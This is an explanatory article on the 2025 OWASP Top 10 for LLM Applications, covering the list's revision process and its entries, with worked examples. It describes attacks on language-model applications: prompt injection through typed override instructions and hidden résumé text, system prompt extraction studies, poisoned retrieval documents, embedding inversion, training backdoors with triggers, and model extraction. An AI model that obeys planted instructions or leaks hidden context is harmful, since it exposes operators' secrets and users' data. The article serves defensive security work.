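# The 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications: what changed and why

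## What the list is and how the 2025 edition was made

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of ten security risks in software that runs on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that produces text in reply to a prompt. Volunteers write it under the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an online community that publishes free articles, methods and tools for software security and is backed by a US non-profit foundation. The first version of the LLM list appeared in August 2023. The 2025 edition, published in November 2024, was the first major revision and remained the current version until August 2026.

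The LLM list borrows its form from OWASP's well-known Top 10 for web applications. Steve Wilson started the LLM project in 2023 while at Contrast Security. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book, he recalls showing a first draft to Contrast's chief technology officer, who had written the web list in 2001, without mentioning that a machine had generated most of it. According to OWASP (2023), the team behind the published version had nearly 500 experts, with more than 125 active contributors. Members wrote up 43 threats and voted in several rounds until ten remained. Version 1.1, a light update, followed in October 2023. Volunteers worked through 35 suggestions and added a first diagram of a typical application, according to OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023). Since the ten entries and their order stayed the same, the two versions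 count as one 2023 list.

The project writes for developers, data scientists and security experts who design and build LLM applications. Each of the ten entries describes a risk and gives common examples, attack scenarios, advice on prevention and links for further reading. The OECD notes in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* that the list imposes no rules and offers no certification. OWASP calls it a "standard awareness document". In OWASP's November 2024 newsletter, Wilson said that overlap between the entries had never bothered him, because he wanted to get people thinking about the risks, not to create a taxonomy of mutually exclusive issues. His view matters for the revision because much of the work was deciding whether a risk deserved its own entry or a few lines in another one.

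### The basic terms, in one chatbot

Suppose a company builds a chatbot for its staff. The developers first write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. The prompt might tell the model to answer only questions about working conditions and not to discuss other people's salaries.

An employee now asks the chatbot how much leave new parents get. The model wasn't trained on the company's rules, so the application looks up the relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). To find the right passage, the application turns texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. "Parental leave" and "time off after a birth" share no words, but their embeddings are close together. A vector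 database stores the embeddings and searches them by similarity. If the chatbot can also file the leave request or email the manager, it is an agent, an LLM system that calls tools and takes actions as well as producing text.

An attacker can exploit any of these parts. The best-known attack is prompt injection, input that makes a model act in ways the application's developer did not intend. An employee can try it directly by typing an instruction to ignore the system prompt, while an outsider can do it indirectly by hiding an instruction in a document that the chatbot will later read. In one scenario from the 2023 list, an applicant uploads a résumé with hidden text that leads the model to report that the candidate is excellent. OWASP attributed the problem to LLMs receiving both instructions and outside data as natural language, without keeping them separate. The 2023 list therefore offered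 no foolproof prevention inside the model. It advised developers to limit what the model can access and to require a person's approval for sensitive actions, such as sending or deleting emails.

Two other attacks need no hidden instructions. In a denial of wallet attack, someone floods the chatbot with long, expensive requests, which runs up the company's bill if it pays for computing by use. In model extraction, someone queries a model many times and keeps the answers, which may let them copy its behaviour or even its parameters.

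### Ten old entries, ten new ones

The table sets the 2023 list beside the 2025 edition, in the order of the older list.

| 2023 rank | 2023 entry | 2025 rank | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Prompt Injection |
| 2 | Insecure Output Handling | 5 | Improper Output Handling |
| 3 | Training Data Poisoning | 4 | Data and Model Poisoning |
| 4 | Model Denial of Service | 10 | Unbounded Consumption |
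| 5 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 3 | Supply Chain |
| 6 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| 7 | Insecure Plugin Design | – | No entry of its own |
| 8 | Excessive Agency | 6 | Excessive Agency |
| 9 | Overreliance | 9 | Misinformation |
| 10 | Model Theft | – | No entry of its own |
| – | Not on the list | 7 | System Prompt Leakage |
| – | Not on the list | 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |

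Guides to the edition disagree about how many of its risks are new. The *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025 Leaders Guide* (2025) lists four as "completely new": System Prompt Leakage, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, Misinformation and Unbounded Consumption. *Why the 2025 Update Matters* puts the number at three, then mentions Unbounded Consumption separately as an addition. Another web guide, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), includes Excessive Agency among the new risks, although that risk was eighth on the 2023 list.

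Counting by subject rather than title, the 2025 edition has two new entries, System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. They are the only two that Infosecurity Magazine described as new in *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. The 2023 list already touched on both, though neither had its own entry. For example, one attack scenario under Prompt Injection has a model repeat its system prompt to an attacker. OWASP's press release of 19 November 2024 described Unbounded Consumption as an expansion of the old denial-of-service entry that now includes unexpected costs. Misinformation replaces Overreliance, whose text already gave misinformation as the first consequence of depending on a model without oversight. On 27 September 2024, the project's working page still listed that entry under its old name, with Wilson in charge of it.

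The year in the title can also be confusing. The team called the list version 2, v2 or "the 2024 list" while working on it, and named it the 2025 edition only in the finished document. Some comparisons, including HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025*, label the column of 2023 entries "2024".

### The survey and the wish for data

The revision began with a survey in early 2024. The GitHub user RubensZimbres (2024) was preparing the data in February, in *OWASP-Survey*. Wilson told the technology writer John P. Mello Jr., in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, that more than 100 responses had come in, about three quarters of them from people who were new to the project or only now becoming active in it. The team had asked respondents for their opinions on the current list and to rank areas the next one might explore. Data privacy stood out among the concerns. Wilson was more surprised that security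 people wanted advice on safety and bias, which had not been part of their job before. Many respondents wrote that their companies were interested in the project, and a lot of those companies were young AI security firms. The survey was therefore a decent guide to what engaged people worried about, but it could not reliably measure how often anything goes wrong.

Wilson knew this, and he wanted the second kind of knowledge too. Other OWASP lists draw heavily on data, including CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public records that give each known software flaw its own number. The LLM team tried to map its risks to such sources, but they fit poorly. Wilson explained why to Mello by comparing them with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into, say, a search box. A program either lets untrusted text through to the database as commands or it does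 not. An LLM application takes in untrusted text all the time, because prompts are untrusted text, so one can only ask to what degree it is vulnerable, and to what. A chatbot that obeys a planted instruction one time in twenty has a real weakness, but it is hard to record as a defect that is present in one version and gone in the next. Wilson said the team was working with MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE programme, and with others on a standard way of recording such risks.

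Meanwhile, the project tried to collect its own data. Emmanuel Guilherme led the work, which aimed to prioritize LLM vulnerabilities using real-world data, according to a project wiki on data gathering. OWASP's *Call for Data!* (2024) invited companies, researchers and security professionals to submit datasets in a common template between 20 May and 30 June 2024, for analysis in July. In its July newsletter, the project still told readers that these contributions would form the basis of the new version.

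The 2025 edition relied less on data than the team had hoped. When the list came out, Wilson described a process of brainstorming, voting and feedback from practitioners. Contributed data may well have shaped the text of some entries, but the ranking rested on expert judgment. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, called the next edition, the 2026 list, the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data.

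### From the April roadmap to the November release

In April 2024 OWASP published a roadmap with ten dated stages and named a core team of sixteen. Ads Dawson, who had led version 1.1, took charge of the list, while Wilson continued to direct the project overall. Members would vote on the existing entries in the second half of April. Anyone could then propose new ones from 15 May to 15 June, with a vote on the proposals in the rest of June. The team would merge and cut entries until 1 August, analyse data and vote on the ranking during August, tidy the texts in September and publish on 1 October. That date was later than Wilson had hoped at the start of the year, when he told Mello that a new list might be ready in the summer.

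The first half went to plan. In OWASP's May 2024 newsletter, the editor, Krishna Sankar, thanked readers for completing a survey on version 1.1, apparently the April vote, and asked for new entries. By mid-June there were 34 candidates. OWASP's June 2024 newsletter listed them and included a half-serious question about whether the Top 10 should become a Top 20 or a Top 40.

Three of the candidates were rewrites of existing entries (Prompt Injection, Supply Chain Vulnerabilities and Overreliance), and a fourth, Sensitive Information Disclosure, had the same name as an existing entry. Several came in near-identical pairs, with two on autonomous agents, two on leaked system prompts and two on runaway use of resources. Five dealt with people who use AI to attack others through deepfakes, cloned voices or automated social engineering. These are real dangers, but they are not flaws in the application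 a developer is building, and none of the five became an entry.

Voting ran from 16 to 30 June. In OWASP's July 2024 newsletter, Sankar described the results as trends and referred readers to the project's GitHub for the raw votes. As expected, prompt injection had very high priority. Agents were rising, RAG was prominent, and attacks on system prompts had gained importance. The vote left open how the list should cover those attacks, and Sankar suggested spreading the subject over three existing entries. If the team had done so, the 2025 edition might have had only one new subject.

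The team missed the roadmap's deadlines of 1 August for merging and 1 September for the vote on the ranking. On 27 September it said on its wiki page *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024) that it was "slightly behind track", and asked for drafts by 4 October, three days after the planned publication date. The page listed eight old entries that had someone in charge of the new text, some already under new names, and marked Insecure Plugin Design for removal. It also listed four "emerging candidates" competing to join them: RAG, System Prompt Leakage, Backdoor Attacks (hidden triggers that someone plants in a model during training) and Insecure Design.

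OWASP's October 2024 newsletter put twelve finalists to the final vote. They were probably the twelve on the September page, although an informal comparison sent out with the ballot still mentioned Insecure Plugin Design. Voters could choose up to ten, and the poll closed on 15 October. Because the list had ten places, the vote would eliminate only two candidates. If the finalists were those on the September page, the two eliminated were Backdoor Attacks and Insecure Design. The core team had done most of the selection earlier, when it reduced the 34 candidates and the old entries to twelve.

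By 6 November the team had a release candidate and was collecting corrections to errors and formatting, according to the meeting summary in OWASP's *Episode 24* (2024). OWASP's download page dates the 2025 list 17 November 2024, while the press release, also distributed through PR Newswire, is dated 19 November, so the document came out two days before it was announced. The roadmap had planned the release for 1 October. The list was therefore 47 days late, and nearly all of the delay had built up between the July results and the October vote.

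### The sponsorship programme

The press release also announced a sponsorship programme for the project. The OWASP Foundation supplied operational resources, but OWASP described these as limited and wanted money for research, guidance and education. Companies could become Gold or Silver sponsors, or Corporate sponsors if they already sponsored OWASP as a whole, and there were terms for start-ups. The eleven initial sponsors included Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, HiddenLayer and Prompt Security, all of which sell security products.

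Firms of this kind stand to gain from a list of AI risks for customers to worry about, though OWASP presents the project as industry-neutral. The final vote had closed a month before the announcement, which suggests that the firms did not simply buy influence over the list. But people from the industry had been involved in the project all along. Itamar Golan, one of the sixteen members of the core team, was also co-founder and chief executive of Prompt Security, which by its own account had supported the work from the start.

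## System prompt leakage and embedding weaknesses, the two new subjects

System Prompt Leakage entered the list in seventh place. In its November 2024 press release, OWASP said that the community had strongly requested the entry and that attackers had already exploited the weakness. Many developers had assumed their prompts were safely isolated, it said, but recent incidents had proved them wrong. The release did not name those incidents. The full entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, links to public collections of extracted prompts, which show that prompts leak but not that the leaks caused harm. Its five links also include one to the prompt behind OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode and one to Prompt Security, the sponsor whose chief executive sat on the core team.

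Later measurements strongly suggest that system prompts leak easily. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. They collected attack queries from open-source security communities, sent each query ten times and looked for the hidden prompt in the replies. When they could reach the developer, they asked for confirmation. Otherwise, they required consistent content in at least seven of the ten replies and the agreement of two researchers. Consistent replies are weaker evidence than a developer's confirmation, because a model could invent a similar, plausible prompt several times. In total, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (89%) leaked their prompts, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% across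 platforms.

About 52% of the applications that leaked their system prompts had an instruction not to reveal them. Even if all 136 applications that did not leak also had such an instruction, about 80% of the applications with one would still have leaked. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to "attention drift", in which the model gives less and less weight to the defensive instruction and more to the attacker's request as it starts its reply.

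### What OWASP considers the real fault

OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It says that disclosure of the prompt "does not present the real risk". The risk arises earlier, when the developer either puts something in the prompt that should never be there, such as a password, or relies on the model for authorization, the decision about who may do what.

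Yang and colleagues found that the developer of a popular travel-planning application had written the access key for a map service into the prompt so that the model could request routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could take the key and use the service at the developer's expense. The developer could have kept the key on a server that added it to the model's route requests before passing them on. The prompt could then leak without exposing the key.

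Only 1.6% of the leaking applications, roughly 17, exposed access secrets. About 5% revealed details of their workflows, a similar share revealed private documents, and 2.9% revealed personal details of the developer. This fits OWASP's claim well, since nearly all the applications leaked but the worst damage was possible only where a developer had put something dangerous in the prompt.

The study also points to a loss that OWASP's claim leaves out. Every leaked prompt contained enough of the application's logic for someone to copy it. Some sellers offer little more than a well-written prompt running on another company's model, so a competitor who obtains the prompt harms them even if it contains no password. OWASP is right about access to systems and data, but these sellers still have a reason to keep their prompts private.

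When Yang and colleagues reported the problem to the six platforms, Alibaba and Baidu rated it a medium-severity vulnerability, and the other four acknowledged the reports without giving a rating. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety issues fit poorly in a bug bounty programme because they are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly. Wilson had the same difficulty when he tried to match the list to CVE records.

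### The bank chatbot and its $5,000 limit

One of OWASP's own examples, a bank's chatbot, is a good test of the claim. The chatbot's system prompt gives a user's transaction limit as $5,000 per day and the total loan amount as $10,000. OWASP warns that attackers who learn these figures can bypass the controls, for instance by making transactions above the limit.

Whether an attacker can exceed the transfer limit depends on where the bank enforces it. Suppose the chatbot passes every transfer request to a server, which adds up the day's transfers and refuses any that would take the total past $5,000. If an attacker takes over a customer's account, sends $4,000 and then asks for another $2,000, the server refuses, even if the attacker has persuaded the chatbot to make the request. The attacker has learned only the limit from reading the prompt, and the bank probably tells its customers that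 anyway.

If the server carries out any transfer the chatbot requests, the sentence in the prompt is the only limit. An attacker who claims that a manager has raised it, or tries some other prompt injection, may get $50,000 out. The bank has this serious flaw whether or not anyone reads the prompt. The attacker can also find the limit without a leak. If a request for $4,900 goes through and one for $5,100 fails, the limit must lie between them. OWASP acknowledges elsewhere in the entry that attackers can work out many of an application's rules by using it.

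The example therefore illustrates the claim poorly. OWASP says attackers can bypass the limit because they know it, but they can bypass it because the server doesn't check it. A better example would be a rule that works only while customers don't know it. If the bank's staff review every transfer above $3,000 for fraud, leaking that threshold does real harm, because a thief can avoid review by sending $2,900 at a time even though the server applies the rule correctly. OWASP's remedy still works, because the chatbot doesn't need the threshold and the developer can leave it out of the prompt.

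The rest of OWASP's advice follows the same reasoning. Developers should enforce permissions in systems that give the same result every time and can be audited. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, developers should split them among several agents, each with only the privileges it needs. OWASP also recommends an independent check on the model's output. Yang and colleagues tested seven defences against leakage and found that extra instructions in the prompt kept the applications useful but stopped few attacks. Output checks and prompts made of learned numbers instead of words gave better protection but made the applications less useful. For most developers, it will be easier to take the dangerous material out of the prompt than to prevent every leak.

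### One entry or three

The team could easily have covered system prompt leakage without a separate entry. Of the two candidate entries on leaked prompts, one dealt with the leak itself and the other with the use of a leaked prompt to get around the system's instructions. In OWASP's July 2024 newsletter, Sankar noted that a discussion on Slack had separated the same two problems, and proposed covering them in three existing entries. Sensitive Information Disclosure would list system instructions among the internal information that developers should protect. Prompt Injection would mention leaked instructions as a source of further attacks. Insecure Output Handling would include advice to filter system instructions out of the model's replies, and Sankar added that the filter should not itself be a system instruction.

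There were good reasons to fold system prompt leakage into other entries. The harm from a leak nearly always takes the form of another risk on the list, as it does in both attack scenarios in the final version of the entry. In one, an attacker finds credentials in the prompt and uses them elsewhere, which is sensitive information disclosure. In the other, an attacker reads the rules against offensive content, links and code execution, then uses prompt injection to get around them. Folding the subject in would also have freed one of the ten places for another finalist.

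But the proposal would have lost the entry's most useful idea, that developers should assume the prompt will leak. That advice would have been hard to find, and confusing, inside entries about preventing leaks. Protecting the instructions and filtering them from replies both treat the wording as the thing to guard, a habit OWASP wanted developers to give up. Since Wilson accepted overlap between entries, a separate entry was the better choice. Its weak point is the title, which emphasizes the leak instead of the design mistake behind it.

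### From the system prompt to all hidden context

In the 2026 edition, OWASP renamed the entry Hidden Context Exposure and widened it to cover all hidden context, meaning everything an application gives the model without showing it to the user. This includes the system prompt, policy documents the application has looked up, and tool schemas, which describe what each tool does and which parameters it accepts. The old warning about the prompt now applies to all of this material. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the new edition by the security company Invicti, quotes OWASP's advice to design "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable".

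The spread of agents explains much of the change. A simple chatbot has little to hide except its instructions, but an agent also has tools, and an attacker who knows what they are can target them more precisely. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training page for developers, describes an attacker who extracts only the tool schemas. The attacker can then name the exact tool and parameters in a later prompt injection, even though no password has leaked and the attacker has broken no rule.

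Meiri (2026) reports in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that attackers often begin by mapping an application in this way, asking harmless-looking questions about its tools, its user roles and what it will refuse. Meiri leads a research group at the internet security company Akamai, which studied more than 170 AI assistants and found that an assistant may refuse a direct request for sensitive information but still reveal its tools and limits. Akamai was preparing to sell a detector for such questions, so it had a commercial interest in emphasizing the danger, but its account agrees with OWASP's earlier remark that users can infer the rules.

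According to Invicti, OWASP now presents exposure as an amplifier of other risks, with severity ranging from informational to critical. It is critical when an attacker can use the exposed context to run code or steal data on a large scale. This is close to Sankar's July 2024 argument, since an amplifier does its damage through other entries, but OWASP kept the subject separate.

Developers have been slow to change their habits. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (October 2026) describes them as still relying on hidden prompts for application logic, safety rules and tool use. It proposes a defence, AdvGuard, that examines how the queries in a series fit together, because someone who extracts a prompt piece by piece may never send a query that looks suspicious alone.

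### From RAG to vectors and embeddings

The eighth entry, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, came from requests for guidance on securing RAG. Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that it was a "must-add" and the biggest development in the new list, because some form of RAG had become the default design for companies' LLM applications. Walsh also welcomed the entry in *OWASP's Updated Top 10 LLM Includes Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, arguing that the 2023 list had dealt mainly with attacks that concerned model makers and had neglected the companies that connect those models to their own documents. Walsh writes for IronCore Labs, which sells encryption for embeddings.

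OWASP's September working page listed the candidate as "RAG", with Sankar in charge of the text. In OWASP's October newsletter it was "Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)", and the final list in November used the current title. OWASP did not explain the change in the press release or the November newsletter.

The new title is broader in one way, because applications also use embeddings for ordinary search and for an agent's memory. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with OWASP, mentions both uses in describing the 2026 entry. But the text of the 2025 entry remained almost entirely about RAG. Most of the risks it describes come from retrieving documents, and a company that retrieved documents by keyword would face them too. Only embedding inversion, the recovery of text from its embedding, depends on the embeddings themselves.

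### A search across two tenants

An application's provider may keep the documents of several customer companies, called tenants, in a single vector database. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* warns that one tenant's query can retrieve another's documents.

A small example shows how this happens without any attack. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough here. A user's query has the embedding (1, 0). The user's own company has a document at (0.6, 0.8), and another tenant has one at (0.8, 0.6). All three have length 1, so one can measure similarity by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results:

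- The user's own document: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6
- The other tenant's document: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8

If the application fetches the closest document, it puts the other company's text into the prompt, and the model may repeat it in the answer. This can happen even when the search works as designed. The same thing could happen within a single company if an ordinary employee's question matches a file that only the personnel department may read.

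A permission filter prevents the leak. The database records who may read each document and compares the query only with documents that the user may read. In the example, this leaves one document, with a similarity of 0.6, and the application returns it. A developer might instead leave the search unchanged and instruct the model not to reveal other customers' documents. This repeats the mistake made with the bank chatbot, because the text is already in the prompt and stays private only if the model follows the instruction.

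The application should also filter documents by the user's permissions before the search picks a result. If it fetches the closest document first and then discards it because the user may not read it, the user gets nothing, even though their own document should have matched. The user can then infer that someone else has a closer one. SC Media reports that the 2026 edition contains a similar warning that attackers in shared systems may be able to infer things about other customers' documents even when authentication is in place.

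### Turning embeddings back into text

Embedding inversion is a way to reconstruct text from its embedding. An attacker who has stolen some embeddings can run a large collection of other texts through the same embedding model, train a second model to turn the resulting numbers back into words, and then give that model the stolen embeddings. This works because an embedding has to preserve much of a text's meaning to be useful for search. Inversion makes it dangerous to protect a vector database less carefully than the documents it came from, which a developer might do because embeddings look like meaningless numbers.

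OWASP warns that attackers can invert embeddings to recover "significant amounts" of the source text, but gives no figure. It refers readers to two studies, *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* and *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*. The second study's subtitle describes an attack that recovers the whole sentence. If the original passages are in the same database as the embeddings, a thief can read them directly. Inversion matters most when a company stores the passages somewhere safer or gives an outside provider only the embeddings.

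None of OWASP's four recommendations deals with inversion directly, although strict access control makes the embeddings harder to steal. Walsh recommends encrypting them, and IronCore sells such encryption. Encryption can make a stolen database useless, but the application still needs a permission filter. Without one, a search across all tenants' encrypted documents can return one the user isn't allowed to see.

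### Poisoned documents and lost empathy

A permission filter does not block a bad document that the user is allowed to read. Suppose an attacker gets a document into the user's collection and words it so closely to the expected question that its embedding is (1, 0). Its similarity to the query is 1, so it ranks above the genuine document, which scores 0.6, and goes into the prompt. It may contain a false statement for the model to repeat or an instruction for the model to follow. OWASP lists insiders and unverified data providers among the possible sources of such documents, and advises developers to accept data only from verified sources and to check the collection regularly.

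This part of the entry overlaps heavily with others, so the case for treating poisoned documents as a separate kind of risk is weak. OWASP's scenario is almost the same as the résumé with hidden text that illustrated prompt injection in the 2023 list, and the 2025 entry on Data and Model Poisoning also covers the manipulation of embedding data. Developers of RAG systems still benefit from having these dangers described in one place, along with practical advice such as using software to detect hidden text before a document enters the collection.

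Some of the other material is hardly about security. OWASP notes that sources may contradict one another, or that a model may rely on what it learned in training when a newer document says otherwise. These are accuracy problems unless someone has planted the contradiction. In the oddest scenario, a user feels overwhelmed by student debt. Before the developer added RAG, the model acknowledged the stress and suggested repayment plans based on income. Afterwards, it told the user to pay quickly and cut back on other spending. OWASP objects that the second answer lacks empathy, and recommends monitoring how retrieval changes the model's behaviour.

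A debt-advice service would have good reason to care about this, but it involves no attacker and no data leak. The scenario makes more sense given Sankar's statement in OWASP's July newsletter that the new version was meant to cover users' safety and trust as well as the operator's security.

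## Entries that were widened, merged or removed

OWASP explained its changes to the old entries less fully than its two additions. Its November 2024 press release gave reasons for widening Unbounded Consumption and Excessive Agency, but none for turning Overreliance into Misinformation or for removing Model Theft and Insecure Plugin Design. Two contributors, Sandy Dunn and Rock Lambros, gave some of the missing reasons in an ITSPmagazine podcast, *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*. Dunn, a company's head of information security, had joined the project early, while Lambros, a consultant, had joined near the end of the revision. The remaining reasons have to be inferred by comparing the old and new texts.

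### From denial of service to uncontrolled inference

The 2023 entry on Model Denial of Service dealt mainly with attackers who overload a model. Four of its six examples were ways of filling the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. OWASP gave unexpected costs as a reason for widening the entry, but the 2023 definition had already mentioned high resource costs, and the entry's first attack scenario ended with a larger bill for the host. The 2025 version named this danger "denial of wallet" and gave it its own example and scenario.

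The bigger change was that OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* identified a common cause of attacks that interrupt a service, drain its owner's money or copy its model. All three depend on the application letting users carry out "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output, and every inference uses computing power that someone pays for. Because the cause is shared, a developer can limit requests without knowing which of the three attacks someone is attempting.

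The rewrite also dropped two cases that matter more now than they did in 2023. In one, a tool built on an LLM reads a web page while answering a harmless question, and text on the page triggers many more page requests. In the other, a query makes an agent such as AutoGPT fill a queue with tasks. A quota on user requests would not stop either, because the user may have made only one request. OWASP kept the advice to limit queued actions but removed these examples of why it is needed.

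### A denial-of-wallet bill

Suppose a company's chatbot runs on a rented model that costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words in which a model processes text, and these prices are invented.) An attacker pastes in 200,000 tokens of text and asks for a long answer, which comes to 4,000 tokens:

- Input: 200,000 × $3 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.60
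- Output: 4,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.06
- Total for one request: $0.66

A script that sends one such request a second makes 3,600 an hour, which costs the company $2,376. If nobody notices for a 48-hour weekend, the bill reaches $114,048. The chatbot may keep answering other users normally, so a monitor that checks only whether the service is up would miss the problem.

A quota of 20 requests an hour cuts the hourly cost to $13.20. OWASP also recommends limiting input size. A limit of 10,000 tokens lowers the price of a request to $0.09, but without a quota the attacker can still run up costs of $324 an hour. With both limits, the hourly cost is $1.80.

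However, the quota applies to each user, so an attacker who opens 180 accounts can again send 3,600 requests an hour. None of OWASP's fifteen recommendations is a ceiling on total spending. One of them, dynamic scaling, adds capacity when demand rises, which helps against denial of service but can make denial of wallet worse. With a spending ceiling, the chatbot stops for everyone once the attacker has used up the budget. The company therefore has to choose between losing money and losing the service, and OWASP doesn't discuss that choice.

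### What was left of Model Theft

Dunn told ITSPmagazine that Model Theft had gone into Unbounded Consumption and said the mergers were meant to add clarity, but only part of Model Theft moved there. The table compares the new entry with OWASP's *LLM10*, the 2023 entry on Model Theft.

| Way of taking a model | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the place where a company stores it | Example and scenario | Recommendations and references only |
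| Leak by an employee | Example and scenario | A passing mention of insider risk |
| Copying it through many queries | Example and scenario | Example |
| Training another model on its answers | Example | Example and scenario |
| Side-channel attack, which gets past input filters to collect details of the model | Example and scenario | Example and scenario |

The common cause explains a runaway bill better than it explains copying a model through queries. At 20 requests an hour, an attacker with one account can collect 14,400 answers in 30 days without exceeding the quota. Each request looks like ordinary use, and the harm comes from what the attacker does with the answers. OWASP seems to have recognized this, because it also recommends measures unrelated to volume. These include hiding the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, which help an attacker copy the model, and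 watermarking the output to detect unauthorized use.

The common cause does not apply to stolen weights, the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone with the file can run the model, and a thief who copies it from a company's storage sends no queries, so limits on inference would not stop the theft. OWASP still recommends access controls for model repositories, a central inventory of models and an approval process for deployment. It also links to an account of how Meta's LLaMA model leaked and to a study on securing weights. But the new entry no longer describes the attack that these controls are meant to prevent.

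Lambros said some organizations may not care about model extraction because they downloaded a public model anyway, which suggests why this loss did not trouble the team much. Many others rent a model and have no weights to guard. But the loss matters to a company that has trained a model further on its own records. The 2025 entry omits OWASP's 2023 warnings that a stolen model could expose sensitive information it contained and that thieves could use their copy to rehearse prompt injections undetected.

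### From the user's trust to the model's error

OWASP's *LLM09*, the 2023 entry on Overreliance, focused on people or systems trusting a model's output without checking it. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* focuses on models producing false or misleading information that looks credible, and treats overreliance as "a related issue" that makes the damage worse.

Lambros told ITSPmagazine that the first list had concentrated on technical risks to models, and that the new entry reflected how much people had come to depend on LLMs for content, communication and decisions. But growing dependence is, if anything, a reason to keep the old title, Overreliance. A likelier reason for the change is that OWASP, on the project's September 2024 wiki page, asked for entry names to match what defines a vulnerability. Overreliance is something users do, while false output comes from the application. This is only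 an inference, since the same page still listed the entry as Overreliance.

The entry's advice changed less than its title. The first two of the eight recommendations, RAG and further training of the model, are meant to make the model right more often. Five of the others are for people who build or use the model, who should check its answers, know its limits, write code securely, get training and design interfaces that don't mislead users.

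OWASP's example of invented package names shows how the two halves of the problem work together. Programmers often build software with packages, ready-made code that they download from public repositories. A coding assistant sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. Attackers can question popular assistants to find invented names that come up often, then publish malicious packages under those names. A programmer who then follows the assistant's suggestion installs the attacker's code.

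The 2023 entry already described a programmer installing a malicious package whose name a model had invented. The 2025 version adds the attackers' preparation, which matters for defence. Until attackers publish a package under the invented name, a programmer can catch the error by looking it up. After that, looking it up gives false reassurance, so the programmer has to check who published the package or install only from a company-approved list.

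In the second scenario, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate enough, patients come to harm, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP states that this requires no malicious attacker. It also cites a real case in which Air Canada lost a lawsuit after its chatbot misinformed travellers.

One reason to include such cases is that readers had asked for this kind of help, as Wilson learned from the survey. Excessive Agency is also a partial precedent, since it needs no attacker either; a badly performing model can delete a user's files by mistake. Denying an agent permission to delete files prevents that harm, whether an attacker has fooled the agent or it has made an error, but no permission setting makes a diagnosis correct. The people who can fix the medical chatbot are mostly those who choose the model, test it and decide whether to offer it at all,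 and they may never read a security list.

The risk of hallucinated software packages clearly belongs on the list, but it didn't need the Misinformation entry, because OWASP describes the same danger under Improper Output Handling. Misinformation mostly adds product safety concerns. Including them is defensible in a document meant to raise awareness, though the entry took one of only ten places.

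### Backdoors and a change of adjective

Training Data Poisoning became Data and Model Poisoning. Poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from to change its behaviour. OWASP's 2023 definition mentioned backdoors, but *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* explains how they work. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as an agreed phrase, so tests that don't include the trigger miss the backdoor. In a new scenario, an attacker uses a backdoor to get past a login check, steal data or run hidden commands.

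The entry therefore covers the same subject as Backdoor Attacks, the candidate that probably lost in the final vote. Ads Dawson was in charge of both texts in September 2024, so he could easily have moved material between them, though OWASP does not record that he did.

The word "Model" in the title also lets the entry cover attacks on the model file itself. In malicious pickling, an attacker hides a program in a common type of Python file, and the program runs as soon as a developer loads the model, even if the training data is clean. But none of the entry's ten recommendations explains how to load a downloaded model safely.

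OWASP did explain why it renamed Insecure Output Handling to Improper Output Handling. On the wiki page, it called some of the existing names "nonsensical" and asked the people in charge of the entries to avoid words such as "insecure". "Improper" is hardly more precise, and the definition in OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* is almost word for word the old one. The entry covers applications that pass a model's output to other software without checking it. For example, if a web page displays unchecked output, a script hidden in it can run in the visitor's browser. The useful changes include new examples on database commands, file paths and email templates.

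The team did not update every old name in the document. The entry on Improper Output Handling still has a comparison with Overreliance, which is no longer an entry, and the entry on Excessive Agency still uses the old name Insecure Output Handling. The remaining old names suggest that the team renamed the entries late.

### Where the plugin advice went

A plugin is an extension that a model can call while it answers a user, for instance to look up the weather or search a database. The 2023 entry on Insecure Plugin Design was about developers who wrote plugins that didn't check the input they received from the model. One plugin accepted part of a database command as plain text, which let an attacker add their own commands.

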